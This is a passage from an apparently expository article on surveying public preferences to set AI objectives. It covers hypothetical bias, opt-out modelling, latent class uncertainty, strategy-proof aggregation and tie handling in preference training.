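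In more recent experiments, answers to hypothetical dilemmas helped predict real choices. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), participants decided whether to divert a loss from some people's earnings to other people's. Their answers to hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier were statistically significant predictors of these decisions. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), whose team included one of the mouse researchers, had 438 people make decisions about minor but real physical harm to humans. One of the researchers explains in Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that participants answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks before they faced the real choice about electric shocks. The hypothetical answers again had some predictive power. Statistically significant predictors can still be inaccurate for individuals, but the claim that hypothetical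 answers are unrelated to behaviour now looks too strong.

People are sometimes more selfish in reality than they say, and sometimes less. In one experiment, participants gave up less money to spare another person pain when the money and the pain were real than when they were hypothetical. In another, participants cheated less on a mathematics test than they had predicted.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but did not want to buy one. Both answers were hypothetical, so the study does not measure hypothetical bias. It is evidence that the cars people want to own can differ from the cars they think should be on the road, so a carmaker that built what people approve of might sell few. More realistic questions would not remove this conflict, because each answer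 may be sincere.

### Telling an AI system what to do

Even with real money at stake, people may find it hard to put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of instructing an AI agent that would gamble on someone's behalf. First, 267 American adults chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would face 13 similar pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's past choices, and another received only the written instructions. The participants later made the 13 new choices themselves. One lottery, picked at random from the agents' choices and the participant's own, paid out real money, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

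The agent given a person's past choices matched 74% of their new ones, and the agent given written instructions matched 71%, compared with 65% for an agent given no information about the person. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. A logit model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so the language model had no advantage over a standard method from economics.

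Most of the problem came from how people wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed them matched 73% of the person's choices. The gap between Claude's instructions and people's own was larger for people who more often broke the rules of expected utility, for example by changing their preference when both lotteries' chances of winning shrank in the same proportion. Such preferences take more words to describe.

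Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When asked which agent should act for them, 56% of those for whom the agent made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance.

Both methods carried real stakes, so the three-point gap is a source of error in addition to hypothetical bias, and it would remain even if every answer were sincere. The results give only modest support for inferring an objective from choices rather than from statements of principle, and lotteries have far fewer attributes than most public decisions.

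### What reduces the bias

In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examined 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy. The most common is a *cheap-talk script*, a short text that tells respondents about hypothetical bias before they begin and asks them to choose as if the choice were real. In studies of food, such scripts usually lowered the amounts people said they would pay, but often left some bias. In one experiment, they worked only for participants who considered the task easy. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that scripts worked better when the good was public, when they came with a reminder of the respondent's budget, and when the bias was larger to begin with.

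Remedies that rely on solemn appeals for honesty have a weaker record. In three of four choice experiments that asked participants to swear an oath to answer truthfully, the oath did not change their stated willingness to pay. Those three experiments included no real choices for comparison, so it is unclear whether the oath failed or there was no bias to remove.

The same gap weakens much of the evidence on remedies. In about half of the 56 tests, researchers compared two hypothetical surveys and counted a lower stated payment as an improvement, which is correct only if people overstate the payment. In a study of payments to encourage better hygiene in Africa, people who had extra time to think asked for smaller payments than people who answered at once. Both groups asked for less than people actually needed, so the extra time made their answers less accurate.

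Surveys can also include a certainty question after each choice, asking respondents how sure they are. Analysts then give less weight to uncertain answers or recode them as votes for the status quo. This has removed much of the bias in some studies, but researchers have not agreed on how to do it. One comparison of three methods concluded that using the wrong one could make the bias worse. Recoding also assumes that unsure respondents prefer the status quo.

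The clearest results come from comparing corrected and uncorrected answers within the same study. In nine studies that Murphy and colleagues examined, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 2.66 without correction and 1.18 with it. The corrections included scripts, reminders and statistical adjustments, so we can't tell from these figures which worked best. Researchers may also have tried corrections mainly where they expected a large bias.

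Where data on real choices exist, analysts can fit one model to both those data and survey answers. The survey shows how people trade off attributes that rarely vary in the market, and the real choices set the model's scale and the overall tendency to buy. Haghani and colleagues report that such joint models usually predict better than models based on surveys alone. In a study of tobacco products, correcting both the scale and the tendency to buy in this way changed forecasts substantially. Analysts can also build the hypothetical choices around something the person has done, such as this morning's journey. In a test with commuters, ordinary survey questions underestimated the value of time, while questions based on real journeys gave values statistically indistinguishable from those behind real choices.

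### Making answers count

Researchers can also try to remove the cause of the bias by letting the survey influence real decisions. The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that people's best strategy is to answer truthfully if they believe their answers might affect both the policy and what they pay. For example, if a "yes" in a single vote makes both a scheme and the tax that funds it more likely, only people who want the scheme at that price gain by saying "yes".

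Penn and Hu's meta-analysis supports this approach. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, stressing that answers mattered reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. The choice experiments that Haghani and colleagues reviewed had more mixed results. In a survey on renewable energy, people were willing to pay more if they believed more strongly that their answers would affect policy, but less if they believed more strongly that they would have to pay. A script that persuades respondents that their answers will affect policy, but not that they will have to pay, could therefore increase the bias.

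When a series of survey answers sets the weights of an AI system's objective, people who know this have a reason to exaggerate. Haghani and colleagues give the example of drivers who oppose a new toll road and so always pick the free route in a survey, however much time the toll road would save them. At least one choice experiment has found participants misrepresenting their preferences to influence the result.

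People can easily exaggerate their preferences under a share-weighted average because a logit model estimates stronger preferences when choices are more consistent. In the bus city, members of the minority could double their estimated weights, and so get the faster bus, by agreeing to choose it 98% of the time instead of 88%. They would not have to misstate which bus they prefer, only to suppress their occasional doubts. One person acting alone in a survey of thousands would have almost no effect, which is why Haghani and colleagues suggest telling respondents how large the sample is. Telling them is less effective against an organised campaign, and it may also persuade people that their answers do not matter.

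A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a rule without randomness can select any of three or more outcomes, and people may rank those outcomes in any order, then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes gain by lying.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found two rules that avoid this obstacle for AI systems that make many separate decisions, each between two options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that utilities add up across decisions. The first rule settles each decision by a vote, counting only which option each person's reported weights favour. Doubling all of one's weights therefore changes nothing, and misreporting which option one prefers can only make that option less likely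 to win. The second rule picks one person at random and follows their reported preferences in every decision. A person's report matters only if they are picked, and in that case an honest report gets them the choices they prefer.

Both rules get people to answer honestly by ignoring how strongly one person feels compared with another, so a large majority with a mild preference can override a small minority with a strong one. This is hard to avoid, because any rule that gives more weight to people who report stronger feelings also gives people a reason to exaggerate.

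Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system receives each person's weights directly, without estimating them from noisy answers. They contrast this with a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) that estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes a median. The method is only approximately strategy-proof, but it works with noisy comparisons. A median limits exaggeration because making an extreme report more extreme does not change which report is in the middle. Like voting, it also ignores how far the extreme reports lie from the rest, even when they are sincere.

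### Decisions with no real choice to compare

For many public uses of AI, nobody can check survey answers against behaviour. In *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) planned an experiment on software that helps social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. Respondents would trade off missed cases of harm against needless investigations, and accuracy against transparency. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that suitable revealed-preference data do not exist and probably never will, since most people will never procure an AI system.

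Among studies comparing survey answers with real choices, Haghani and colleagues counted only seven that observed people going about their lives, and 39 whose "real" choices took place in a laboratory or a similar setting, typically with one randomly selected choice becoming binding. They argue that partly realistic studies are still informative. Researchers could, for instance, survey people about self-driving cars straight after a test drive and compare their answers with those of people who had not had one.

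Designers can also calculate how large a bias would have to be to change a decision. In the Dutch transport survey, policy 7, which raises tax and travel time but reduces deaths and injuries, scored higher than its exact opposite under the share-weighted average. If respondents overstated what they would pay for everything else, the true weight on tax is larger than estimated. Policy 7 stays ahead until the overstatement reaches a factor of about 1.6. It would still be ahead at the median bias that Murphy and colleagues found, 1.35, but not at the mean, 2.60.

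## What it means when people decline to choose

Policy 7 beats its exact opposite under most of the rules applied to the Dutch data, but most respondents opposed both policies. A government can usually leave things as they are, so it also needs to know how policy 7 compares with doing nothing. That depends on what people mean when they opt out. They may do so for several reasons:

- They think the status quo is better than anything on offer. This is an ordinary preference, and an objective should count it like any other.
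- The options seem equally good to them, so they do not mind which one the system picks.
- They find the task too hard or too long. The opt-out then reveals little about the options.
- They object to the trade-off itself, such as exchanging lives for money. In this case a refusal may be the strongest opinion in the survey.
- They choose the status quo out of habit, or because causing harm by acting feels worse than allowing it by doing nothing.

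Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, describe earlier research in which people opted out more often when the options were similarly attractive, or when the trade-off was difficult and emotional. Decisions about who gets a kidney or whom a car should protect involve difficult, emotional trade-offs, so researchers who survey people about them should expect many to decline to choose.

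The characteristics of people who opt out can suggest why they do. In the experiment reported in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, 44% of participants declined screening at least once. The odds of declining were about 1.8 times as high among people who worried little about the disease, and lower among those who always attended cervical screening. People who found the tasks difficult were no more likely to decline. So most of these refusals look like sincere judgements that screening was not worth it, though this may not be true of other surveys.

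### How models treat an opt-out

The simplest method gives the opt-out a utility of its own, the *status quo constant* c. With two other options on offer, the logit formula becomes

P(opt-out) = exp(c) / [exp(c) + exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2))]

The constant covers every reason for refusing that the attributes do not explain, so its size alone cannot show whether people like the status quo or are tired of the questions.

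A *nested logit* puts the offered options in one group and allows their random terms to be correlated. Someone who dislikes one proposed bus route for reasons the researchers did not record will tend to dislike the other route too. This makes the model more realistic within a single task, but it does little to explain people who opt out of every task.

Many respondents to a survey can choose the status quo every time. *Serial Nonparticipation in Repeated Discrete Choice Models*, by von Haefen, Massey and Adamowicz, uses a 1995 survey on forest management in which 429 people each made eight choices among two plans and the status quo. The plans varied in caribou numbers, wilderness area, limits on recreation, forestry jobs and income tax. Eighty-eight people chose the status quo every time, and the rest chose it in 49% of tasks. If all 429 had been equally likely to choose it, only about seven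 would have done so eight times in a row.

Some analysts delete the constant refusers, which discards their opinions and can bias the estimates for everyone else. Adding a status quo constant keeps them in the data but assumes that they make the same trade-offs as other people. A *hurdle model* instead assumes that some people never consider the trade-offs at all. If h is the probability of being such a person, then

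P(always opting out) = h + (1 − h) × P(opt-out in task 1) × P(opt-out in task 2) × …

The second term is for people who do weigh the options and happen to prefer the status quo each time.

The choice of model can decide whether a plan appears worthwhile. Von Haefen and colleagues valued a plan that would increase the caribou population from 400 to 600, double the wilderness area and tighten the limits on recreation. In an ordinary logit, the median value was −$33 per person (in 1995 Canadian dollars) if the calculation included the status quo constant and $105 if it did not. In the hurdle models, the value ranged from $25 to $116. Part of that range comes from the value analysts assign to the refusers. Giving them the same value as everyone else is reasonable if they found the survey confusing, but zero or a negative value is more suitable if they oppose government intervention. The survey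 had no data that could show which explanation was true.

The evidence that the refusers were a separate kind of person is also weaker than it first looks. Adding a hurdle to the ordinary logit raised the log-likelihood from −2,948 to −2,743. But letting the weights and the constant vary from person to person raised it to −2,620 without a hurdle, and adding a hurdle to that model raised it only to −2,605. The refusers may have been at one end of a continuous range of attachment to the status quo.

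*Hurdle and Latent Class Approaches to Serial Non-Participation in Choice Models* proposes using latent classes to account for people who always opt out. Suppose 20% of people belong to such a class, and everyone else opts out of 49% of tasks. Someone who opts out of two tasks in a row has only a 0.51 probability of belonging to that class, but after eight in a row the probability is 0.99. A short survey therefore cannot separate people who reject the whole exercise from people who disliked a few options. Even a long survey does not reveal why people in that class refuse.

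### What forcing a choice changes

Researchers can avoid these problems by removing the opt-out, but then people who would have refused have to pick something. Veldwijk and colleagues tested the effect on 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes. Each person made nine choices between two lifestyle programmes, and made the same nine choices with "none" as a third option. Some made the forced choices first and others made them second.

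When respondents could decline, they chose one of the programmes 54% of the time. About 22% always declined and 23% never did. The attributes ranked in the same order of importance with and without the opt-out, with cost first and expected weight loss second, but one trade-off changed considerably. Based on their forced choices, respondents would pay €44 a year for a general exercise schedule instead of a flexible one, compared with €19 based on their choices with an opt-out. They would pay more for individual consultations and for losing weight when they had the opt-out, though those differences could be due to chance.

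Many of the refusals were probably sincere, because 54% of respondents had said earlier in the questionnaire that they probably or certainly would not join any lifestyle programme. But less educated respondents declined more often, and so did people who got the opt-out in the first half. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that the forced choices gave people practice, which made the later tasks easier. Alternatively, people who had already picked a programme nine times may have felt committed to wanting one. Either way, at least some refusals depended on the questionnaire's design.

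A *dual response* question gets both kinds of answer by asking respondents first to choose between the options, then to say whether they would take their choice or have nothing. The experiment in *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used this design to stop people from declining just to save effort, and *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review, strongly recommends it. The design suits products and services, but it is less suitable for moral questions because someone who objects to a trade-off still has to make it before they can refuse.

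### Policy 7 against doing nothing

The Dutch transport survey shows how much can depend on the constant. Opposing a scheme meant keeping the status quo, and Martinho and colleagues estimated a constant for opposition in each class. The table compares this constant with the class's utility for policy 7, which raises tax and travel time and reduces deaths and injuries. The last column applies the logit formula to their difference.

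| Class | Share | Policy 7 | Doing nothing | Difference | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −1.91 | −0.52 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Want-it-all | 65% | 2.04 | 1.52 | +0.52 | 63% |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.64 | 1.24 | −2.88 | 5% |
| Weighted by share | | 0.70 | 1.19 | −0.49 | 44% |

The share-weighted average keeps the status quo, because policy 7 averages 0.70 and the status quo averages 1.19. A majority vote by class adopts policy 7, because the want-it-all class, with 65% of people, prefers it. If a designer dismisses the constants as habit, the status quo's average falls to zero and the share-weighted average also adopts policy 7.

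The model predicts that 44% of individual answers would support policy 7, which matches the survey, so a referendum among the respondents would have rejected it. The vote by class adopts the policy only because it treats the want-it-all class as unanimous, when more than a third of that class's answers would oppose it. A vote by class can therefore approve a policy that most people voted against, even when it weights each class by its share.

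The same differences appear across the survey's 16 policies. Five pass under the average if it includes the constants, and eight pass if it does not. Five also pass under the vote by class, but they include policy 7 and not policy 11, which cuts tax, travel time and deaths but increases injuries.

The utilities that Martinho and colleagues published include the constant in each policy's score. This doesn't change how the policies rank against each other, but it counts resistance to change as support for change when a policy is compared with doing nothing. A designer who assumed that doing nothing scores zero would approve 11 of the 16 policies, including both policy 7, which has a published score of 1.88, and its exact opposite.

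It is hard to say how much of the constant a designer should count. Respondents may have distrusted large government schemes or disbelieved the forecasts. The constant may also reflect the attributes themselves, because every scheme moved all four up or down. If paying an extra €300 bothers people more than saving €300 pleases them, and they feel similarly about time and safety, then every scheme looks worse than its gains and losses suggest. This experiment cannot distinguish such a dislike of losses from an attachment to the status quo, so both end up in the constant. A designer who dropped the constant because it seemed like habit might be ignoring a real preference about tax and safety.

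The designer can at least calculate the threshold at which the decision changes. Policy 7 passes under the average if 41% or more of the weighted constant comes from habit, confusion or something else that should not count. A follow-up question asking opponents for their reasons would help show whether the true share is above or below 41%.

### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask the self-driving car to ignore who the people were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether having that option changed people's answers. They randomly assigned 2,352 American and British participants to two groups. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

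When forced to choose, 87.7% said that cars should save women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it, so almost everyone wanted gender to have a weight of zero. A logit fitted to the forced answers would instead give saving a woman rather than a man a utility advantage of about 2, as large as the gap between the safer and the faster bus for the majority in the invented city. The forced answers may still be sincere, because people can favour women slightly when they have to break a tie and also think that a car should never use gender to break one. If so, the logit gives gender a large weight because nearly everyone has the same slight preference, not because anyone's preference is strong.

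Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, defended the Moral Machine, which most of them had helped to create. They pointed out that the first two answers in the new survey contained the word "kill" but the third did not. The third answer could have described the same policy as a car that would "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had changed the third answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% of participants still wanted cars to ignore gender.

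Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The middle position, which meant equal treatment, was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where users still favoured the young. The sliders started at an estimate of each user's preference based on their earlier choices, which may have pulled users away from the middle. In the first study by Bigman and Gray, about 80% of participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. All the methods suggest that an objective meant to follow public opinion should ignore gender and status, but the answer for age depends on how researchers ask the question.

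"Treat them equally" is also an incomplete instruction. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it specifies what a car should ignore but not what it should do. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, choosing at random gives each the same chance of survival, while always staying on course kills the woman. Both rules ignore gender. In their experiment, people found staying on course the most attractive way to be impartial, ahead of a random choice. Setting the weights on personal traits to zero in an AI system's objective therefore creates ties, and designers need a separate rule to settle them.

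### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", while a second group of 60 had to pick a patient. If undecided people pick at random when forced to choose, splitting the first group's coin flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the second group's votes. The researchers rejected this hypothesis, so forced votes are not a safe substitute for votes that record indecision.

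*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to similar questions with those of language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In one experiment, each model answered 14 forced-choice questions 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, and the models in 0.2% to 6%. In another experiment, people and models could flip a coin, but the models rarely did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but their pattern of indecision still did not fully match people's.

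The 17% figure combines people who disagree with each other and people who are unsure. Asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, so we should expect some of the gap. The coin-flip result is more worrying for a hospital that wants advice, because a model that always names a patient hides cases where many people would not want to choose.

### What a 50–50 split can hide

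Chidambaram and colleagues proved that one two-way comparison per person cannot distinguish two opposed groups from general indifference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, extend the problem to people who would rather not answer. For a question with options A and B, they count an answer of A as +1, an answer of B as −1 and a refusal or tie as 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

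- μ (mu), the average answer
- τ (tau), the variance between people's own long-run average answers, which measures lasting disagreement
- α (alpha), the share of answers that would be refusals or ties if the survey allowed them

They assume that people who are forced to answer against their will flip a fair coin. Option A then gets a fraction (1 + μ) / 2 of the answers, which reveals μ but not τ or α. The theorem states that any values of τ and α are possible as long as

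α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits exist because people who often decline cannot also lean strongly to one side on average. Someone who would decline 40% of the time, for example, has an average answer between −0.6 and +0.6. If A wins by 70% to 30%, μ is 0.4, so up to 60% of people might have preferred not to answer. With an even split, μ is zero and all three extreme cases in the table are possible.

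| Cause of the 50–50 split | Same person changes answer when asked again | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 50% | 0% |
| Two lasting groups | 0% | 0% |
| Universal indecision | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question reveals the lasting groups. In every row, two different people disagree half the time, and τ is twice the gap between that rate and the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answers. But repetition cannot separate noise from indecision, because undecided people who are forced to choose answer at random, so their answers change too. Letting people abstain reveals indecision but does not separate noise from lasting groups. A survey therefore needs both repetition and an option to abstain to estimate noise, indecision and lasting groups.

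If people's answers differ because of noise, collecting more answers will average it out. If they differ because groups have lasting disagreements, designers need an aggregation rule or separate systems. If everyone is undecided, designers should find out why before they build anything. Letting people abstain also adds less work to a survey than collecting repeated answers. The sample sizes that Saravanan and colleagues prove sufficient include 16 times as many pairs of repeated answers as answers with an option to abstain.

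They tested the theorem only on simulated data that satisfied its assumptions, and real people do not seem to guess evenly between the options when forced to choose. In the first study by Bigman and Gray, 97.9% of people wanted equal treatment of men and women. If those people had chosen at random when forced, at most about 51% of the forced answers would have favoured women, but 87.7% did. Saravanan and colleagues point out that uneven guessing makes forced answers even less informative, because μ then mixes people's real preferences with the way they guess. The order effect among the diabetes patients suggests that allowing abstention may also change how people answer.

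### Ties in language model training

Developers who train language models on comparisons usually discard ties, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note. They tried two older statistical models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of them, a judge prefers response A only if its advantage exceeds a threshold:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − a)))

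where d is A's reward minus B's and a is the threshold. The probability of preferring B has the same form with −d in place of d, and the rest is the probability of a tie. With a threshold of 1.1, two equally good responses tie half of the time.

Adding near-identical pairs to the training data made translations and summaries worse under ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), but not under the versions with a tie probability, where the pairs were labeled as ties. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model on 20,000 comparisons, up to 30% of them ties, and it predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO. In both studies the ties came from automatic quality scores, not from people who had declined to choose.

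The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so two excellent responses are as likely to tie as two unacceptable ones. If an annotator rejects both responses to a medical question as dangerous and the developers record a tie, training moves the two rewards closer together but doesn't lower both. A choice experiment avoids this by giving the status quo its own utility, which can be higher than that of every option offered. Developers could do the same by asking annotators whether they would rather the system gave neither response, and by including a refusal to answer among the options the system learns to score.

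## How sure one can be of the groups

The calculations for policies 3 and 7 took the three Dutch classes as given. But researchers who fit a latent class model can be wrong about how many classes there are, how large each is, what its members want, and who belongs to it. A larger survey would give better estimates of the shares and weights but would not settle whether the classes are real groups.

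### How many classes

Adding a class almost always improves the fit, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

where k is the number of parameters, N the sample size and L the likelihood. A lower BIC is better. In the Dutch model, each extra class adds six parameters: four attribute weights, a status quo constant and a parameter for the class share. Martinho and colleagues set N to the number of answers. The last column of the table is a new calculation that sets it to the number of people.

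| Classes | Log-likelihood | BIC, N = 1,584 answers | BIC, N = 99 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −721.2 | 1,479.3 | 1,465.4 |
| 2 | −659.6 | 1,400.3 | 1,369.8 |
| 3 | −622.1 | 1,369.5 | 1,322.4 |
| 4 | −595.8 | 1,361.0 | 1,297.2 |

The BIC was still falling at four classes, the most the researchers tried. They kept three because they thought four or more would be too many to interpret meaningfully. They also noted that the fourth class improved the log-likelihood by less than 4%, which is true as a percentage of the one-class figure (3.7%) but not of the three-class figure (4.2%).

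The four-class model's lead widens from about 9 points to about 25 if N is the number of people instead of the number of answers. There is a good case for counting people, because classes are groups of people, and 16 answers from one person reveal less about how many groups exist than one answer from each of 16 people. A lead of d points corresponds roughly to odds of exp(d / 2) to 1, so the odds in favour of four classes over three are about 70 to 1 when counting answers and almost 300,000 to 1 when counting people. These odds rely on a large-sample approximation and should not be taken literally for 99 people, but both counts favour the four-class model, which the researchers set aside.

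Their choice is defensible if the public has to understand and debate the classes, but it could affect decisions. The want-it-all class contains 65% of people, so it decides every majority vote by class. If the fourth class came from splitting this class, and a part containing more than 15% of the population preferred policy 3, the vote would switch from policy 7 to policy 3.

Martinho and colleagues rely on a 2007 simulation study by Nylund and colleagues, who generated data from a known number of classes and checked which criteria recovered that number. The BIC was the most reliable information criterion, but a bootstrap test was more reliable. That test simulates many data sets from the model with fewer classes and counts how often adding a class improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. Such studies show how well a criterion counts classes that exist, so they give less guidance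 where preferences vary smoothly and there is no correct number of classes.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* cites the same study for the claim that four classes are typically appropriate for a sample of 829. Sample size can limit how many classes researchers can detect, but it doesn't affect how many exist.

The BIC can also miss small minorities. In the Dutch survey, if N is the number of answers, a new class must raise the log-likelihood by at least 22 to offset the BIC's penalty for its six parameters. If the whole gain comes from 14 people, the new class must make their sets of answers about five times as probable on average, or more than 80 times if it comes from only five people. A group that makes up 5% of the population could therefore have distinctive views and still not get its own class.

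### How large each class is

The smallest Dutch class, the financially driven, rests on about 14 people, and the efficient class on about 21. The model calculates the shares from one parameter per class, with the financially driven class fixed at zero as the reference. The want-it-all parameter is 1.54, with a standard error of 0.33, and the efficient parameter is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.43. The want-it-all share is then

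exp(1.54) / [1 + exp(1.54) + exp(0.44)] = 65%

Lowering the want-it-all parameter by two standard errors reduces the want-it-all class's share to 48%, and raising it by two increases the share to 78%. At 48%, the class loses its majority, so a vote by class would choose policy 3. Under the share-weighted average, policy 7 still leads policy 3, but only narrowly, as its score falls from 0.70 to 0.09 and policy 3's rises from −0.70 to −0.09. Raising the efficient parameter by two standard errors instead has a similar effect, leaving the want-it-all class with 50% and policy 7 with a score of 0.18.

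These new calculations change one parameter at a time, so they probably exaggerate the range. Both parameters are relative to the same small class, and if the survey included too few of its members, both would be too high. If researchers knew everyone's class for certain, sampling error alone would give a range of about 55% to 74%. The want-it-all class therefore probably has a majority among Dutch car commuters, but 99 people are too few to be sure.

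A group's share also depends on whom the researchers leave out. Vij and Hess analysed a British survey about COVID-19 vaccines and put 8.7% of the sample in a vaccine-resistant class. They had already excluded 188 of the 2,335 participants for expressing no willingness to consider vaccination, because people who reject every vaccine do not make the trade-offs the model assumes. If those 188 people count as resistant, the share is about 16%, and an objective that used the published share would then give this group about half its proper weight.

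### What each class wants

Small classes also have less certain weights. The next table adds a range to each earlier estimate of the extra annual tax that a Dutch class would accept to prevent one traffic death a year. Each range comes from moving the weight on deaths two standard errors in each direction while keeping the weight on tax fixed.

| Class | People | Tax per death prevented | Range |
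|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14 | €13 | −€1 to €27 |
| Want-it-all | 64 | €87 | €70 to €105 |
| Efficient | 21 | €21 | −€1 to €43 |

The want-it-all class clearly values road safety more than the others do, but there is only weak evidence that the two small classes would pay anything for it. Martinho and colleagues conclude that the financially driven class cares only about tax, because no other attribute has a statistically significant weight in that class. But the class has only 14 people, so an attribute can matter a good deal to them and still not reach significance. A designer who set the other weights to zero would be treating these people as indifferent to traffic deaths without good evidence that they are.

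### Who belongs to which class

Researchers often want to know about the members of each class, such as their age or attitudes. As a common shortcut, they assign each person to the most likely class and treat the assignment as certain. Some of these assignments are wrong, so each group is a mixture of classes, and the groups look more alike than the true classes are. *StepMix* (2023), which presents software for these models, notes that the groups become more similar as the error rate rises.

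In the earlier example, two classes have shares of 60% and 40%, and their members choose the safer option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Everyone answers three times. Anyone who chooses the safer option at least twice most likely belongs to the first class, and everyone else most likely belongs to the second. Assigning people to their most likely class puts 10.4% of the first class and 21.6% of the second in the wrong group. Suppose also that 30% of the first class and 80% of the second own a car.

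| Method | Car owners, class 1 | Car owners, class 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Likeliest class | 37% | 72% | 35 points |
| Weighting by membership probability | 40% | 66% | 26 points |

Counting each person in both classes, in proportion to their membership probabilities, shrinks the gap further, even though it seems more careful. The probabilities come only from the choices, so a car owner who made two safe choices counts mostly towards the first class, although owning a car makes the second class more likely. Bakk and Kuha (2020), in *Relating latent class membership to external variables*, advise against the uncorrected shortcut and say that drawing each person's class at random several times from the membership probabilities works no better.

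Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars (2004), in *Estimating Latent Structure Models with Categorical Variables*, proposed a correction based on the error rates, which researchers can calculate from the fitted model. In the example, car owners in the first assigned group make up 23.0% of the population, and car owners in the second make up 27.0%. Let a be the fraction of the population who own a car and truly belong to the first class, and b the same for the second. Then

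0.230 = 0.896a + 0.216b

0.270 = 0.104a + 0.784b

The solution is a = 0.18 and b = 0.32. Dividing them by the class shares of 0.6 and 0.4 recovers the true 30% and 80%.

The original method could handle only categorical traits. Vermunt (2010) offered two improved versions in *Latent Class Modeling with Covariates*. One turns the equations into a weight for each person. In the example, someone in the first assigned group counts as 1.15 people in the first class and −0.15 in the second. According to Bakk and Kuha, negative weights are normal and cause trouble only if they lead to impossible estimates, which is more likely when the classes are hard to tell apart. The other fits a second latent class model that treats the assigned class as a noisy measurement with known error rates. Bakk and Kuha recommend either version for studying what predicts membership, but they consider the weights more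 robust for comparing the classes on a numerical outcome.

Research on attitudes to technology now uses these corrections. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies the weighting version to compare groups with different views of AI risk on nine concerns about driving safety. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), which covers battery swapping for British electric cars, compares outcomes using weights and studies who belongs to each class using the second latent class model.

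A correction fixes averages but not individual assignments. In the example, 15% of people are in the wrong group, and one cannot tell from the equations which people they are. A company that gave each person the system designed for their most likely group would give those people the wrong system.

The shortcut can also make a minority look smaller than it is. If the second class has 10% of the population instead of 40%, only people who make three fast choices in a row are assigned to it. Two thirds of its members then count as part of the majority, and its apparent share falls to 4%. Designers should therefore take class shares from the model instead of counting the people assigned to each class.

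### Attitudes inferred from membership probabilities

Vij and Hess used membership probabilities to calculate the average attitudes of each class in the vaccine survey. After the exclusions, the sample was 2,147 British adults surveyed in August and September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the British public. In each of six tasks, participants could choose a free or paid version of either of two vaccines, or no vaccine. The vaccines varied in features including protection, side effects, waiting time and cost.

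The model divided the sample into three classes. The largest, with 53.0% of the sample, chose a free vaccine 88% of the time. Another, with 38.3%, chose a paid vaccine 63% of the time, and the resistant class chose no vaccine 48% of the time. Participants had also rated their agreement with various statements in the survey on a scale from 1 to 5.

The resistant class agreed most strongly that developing a vaccine quickly carried significant risks (3.78, compared with 3.10 in the class that would pay and 3.27 in the largest class) and was the least worried about COVID-19. The largest class agreed most strongly that health care should be free for all. These answers were not used to form the classes, so their fit with the classes is evidence that the classes reflect real differences between people.

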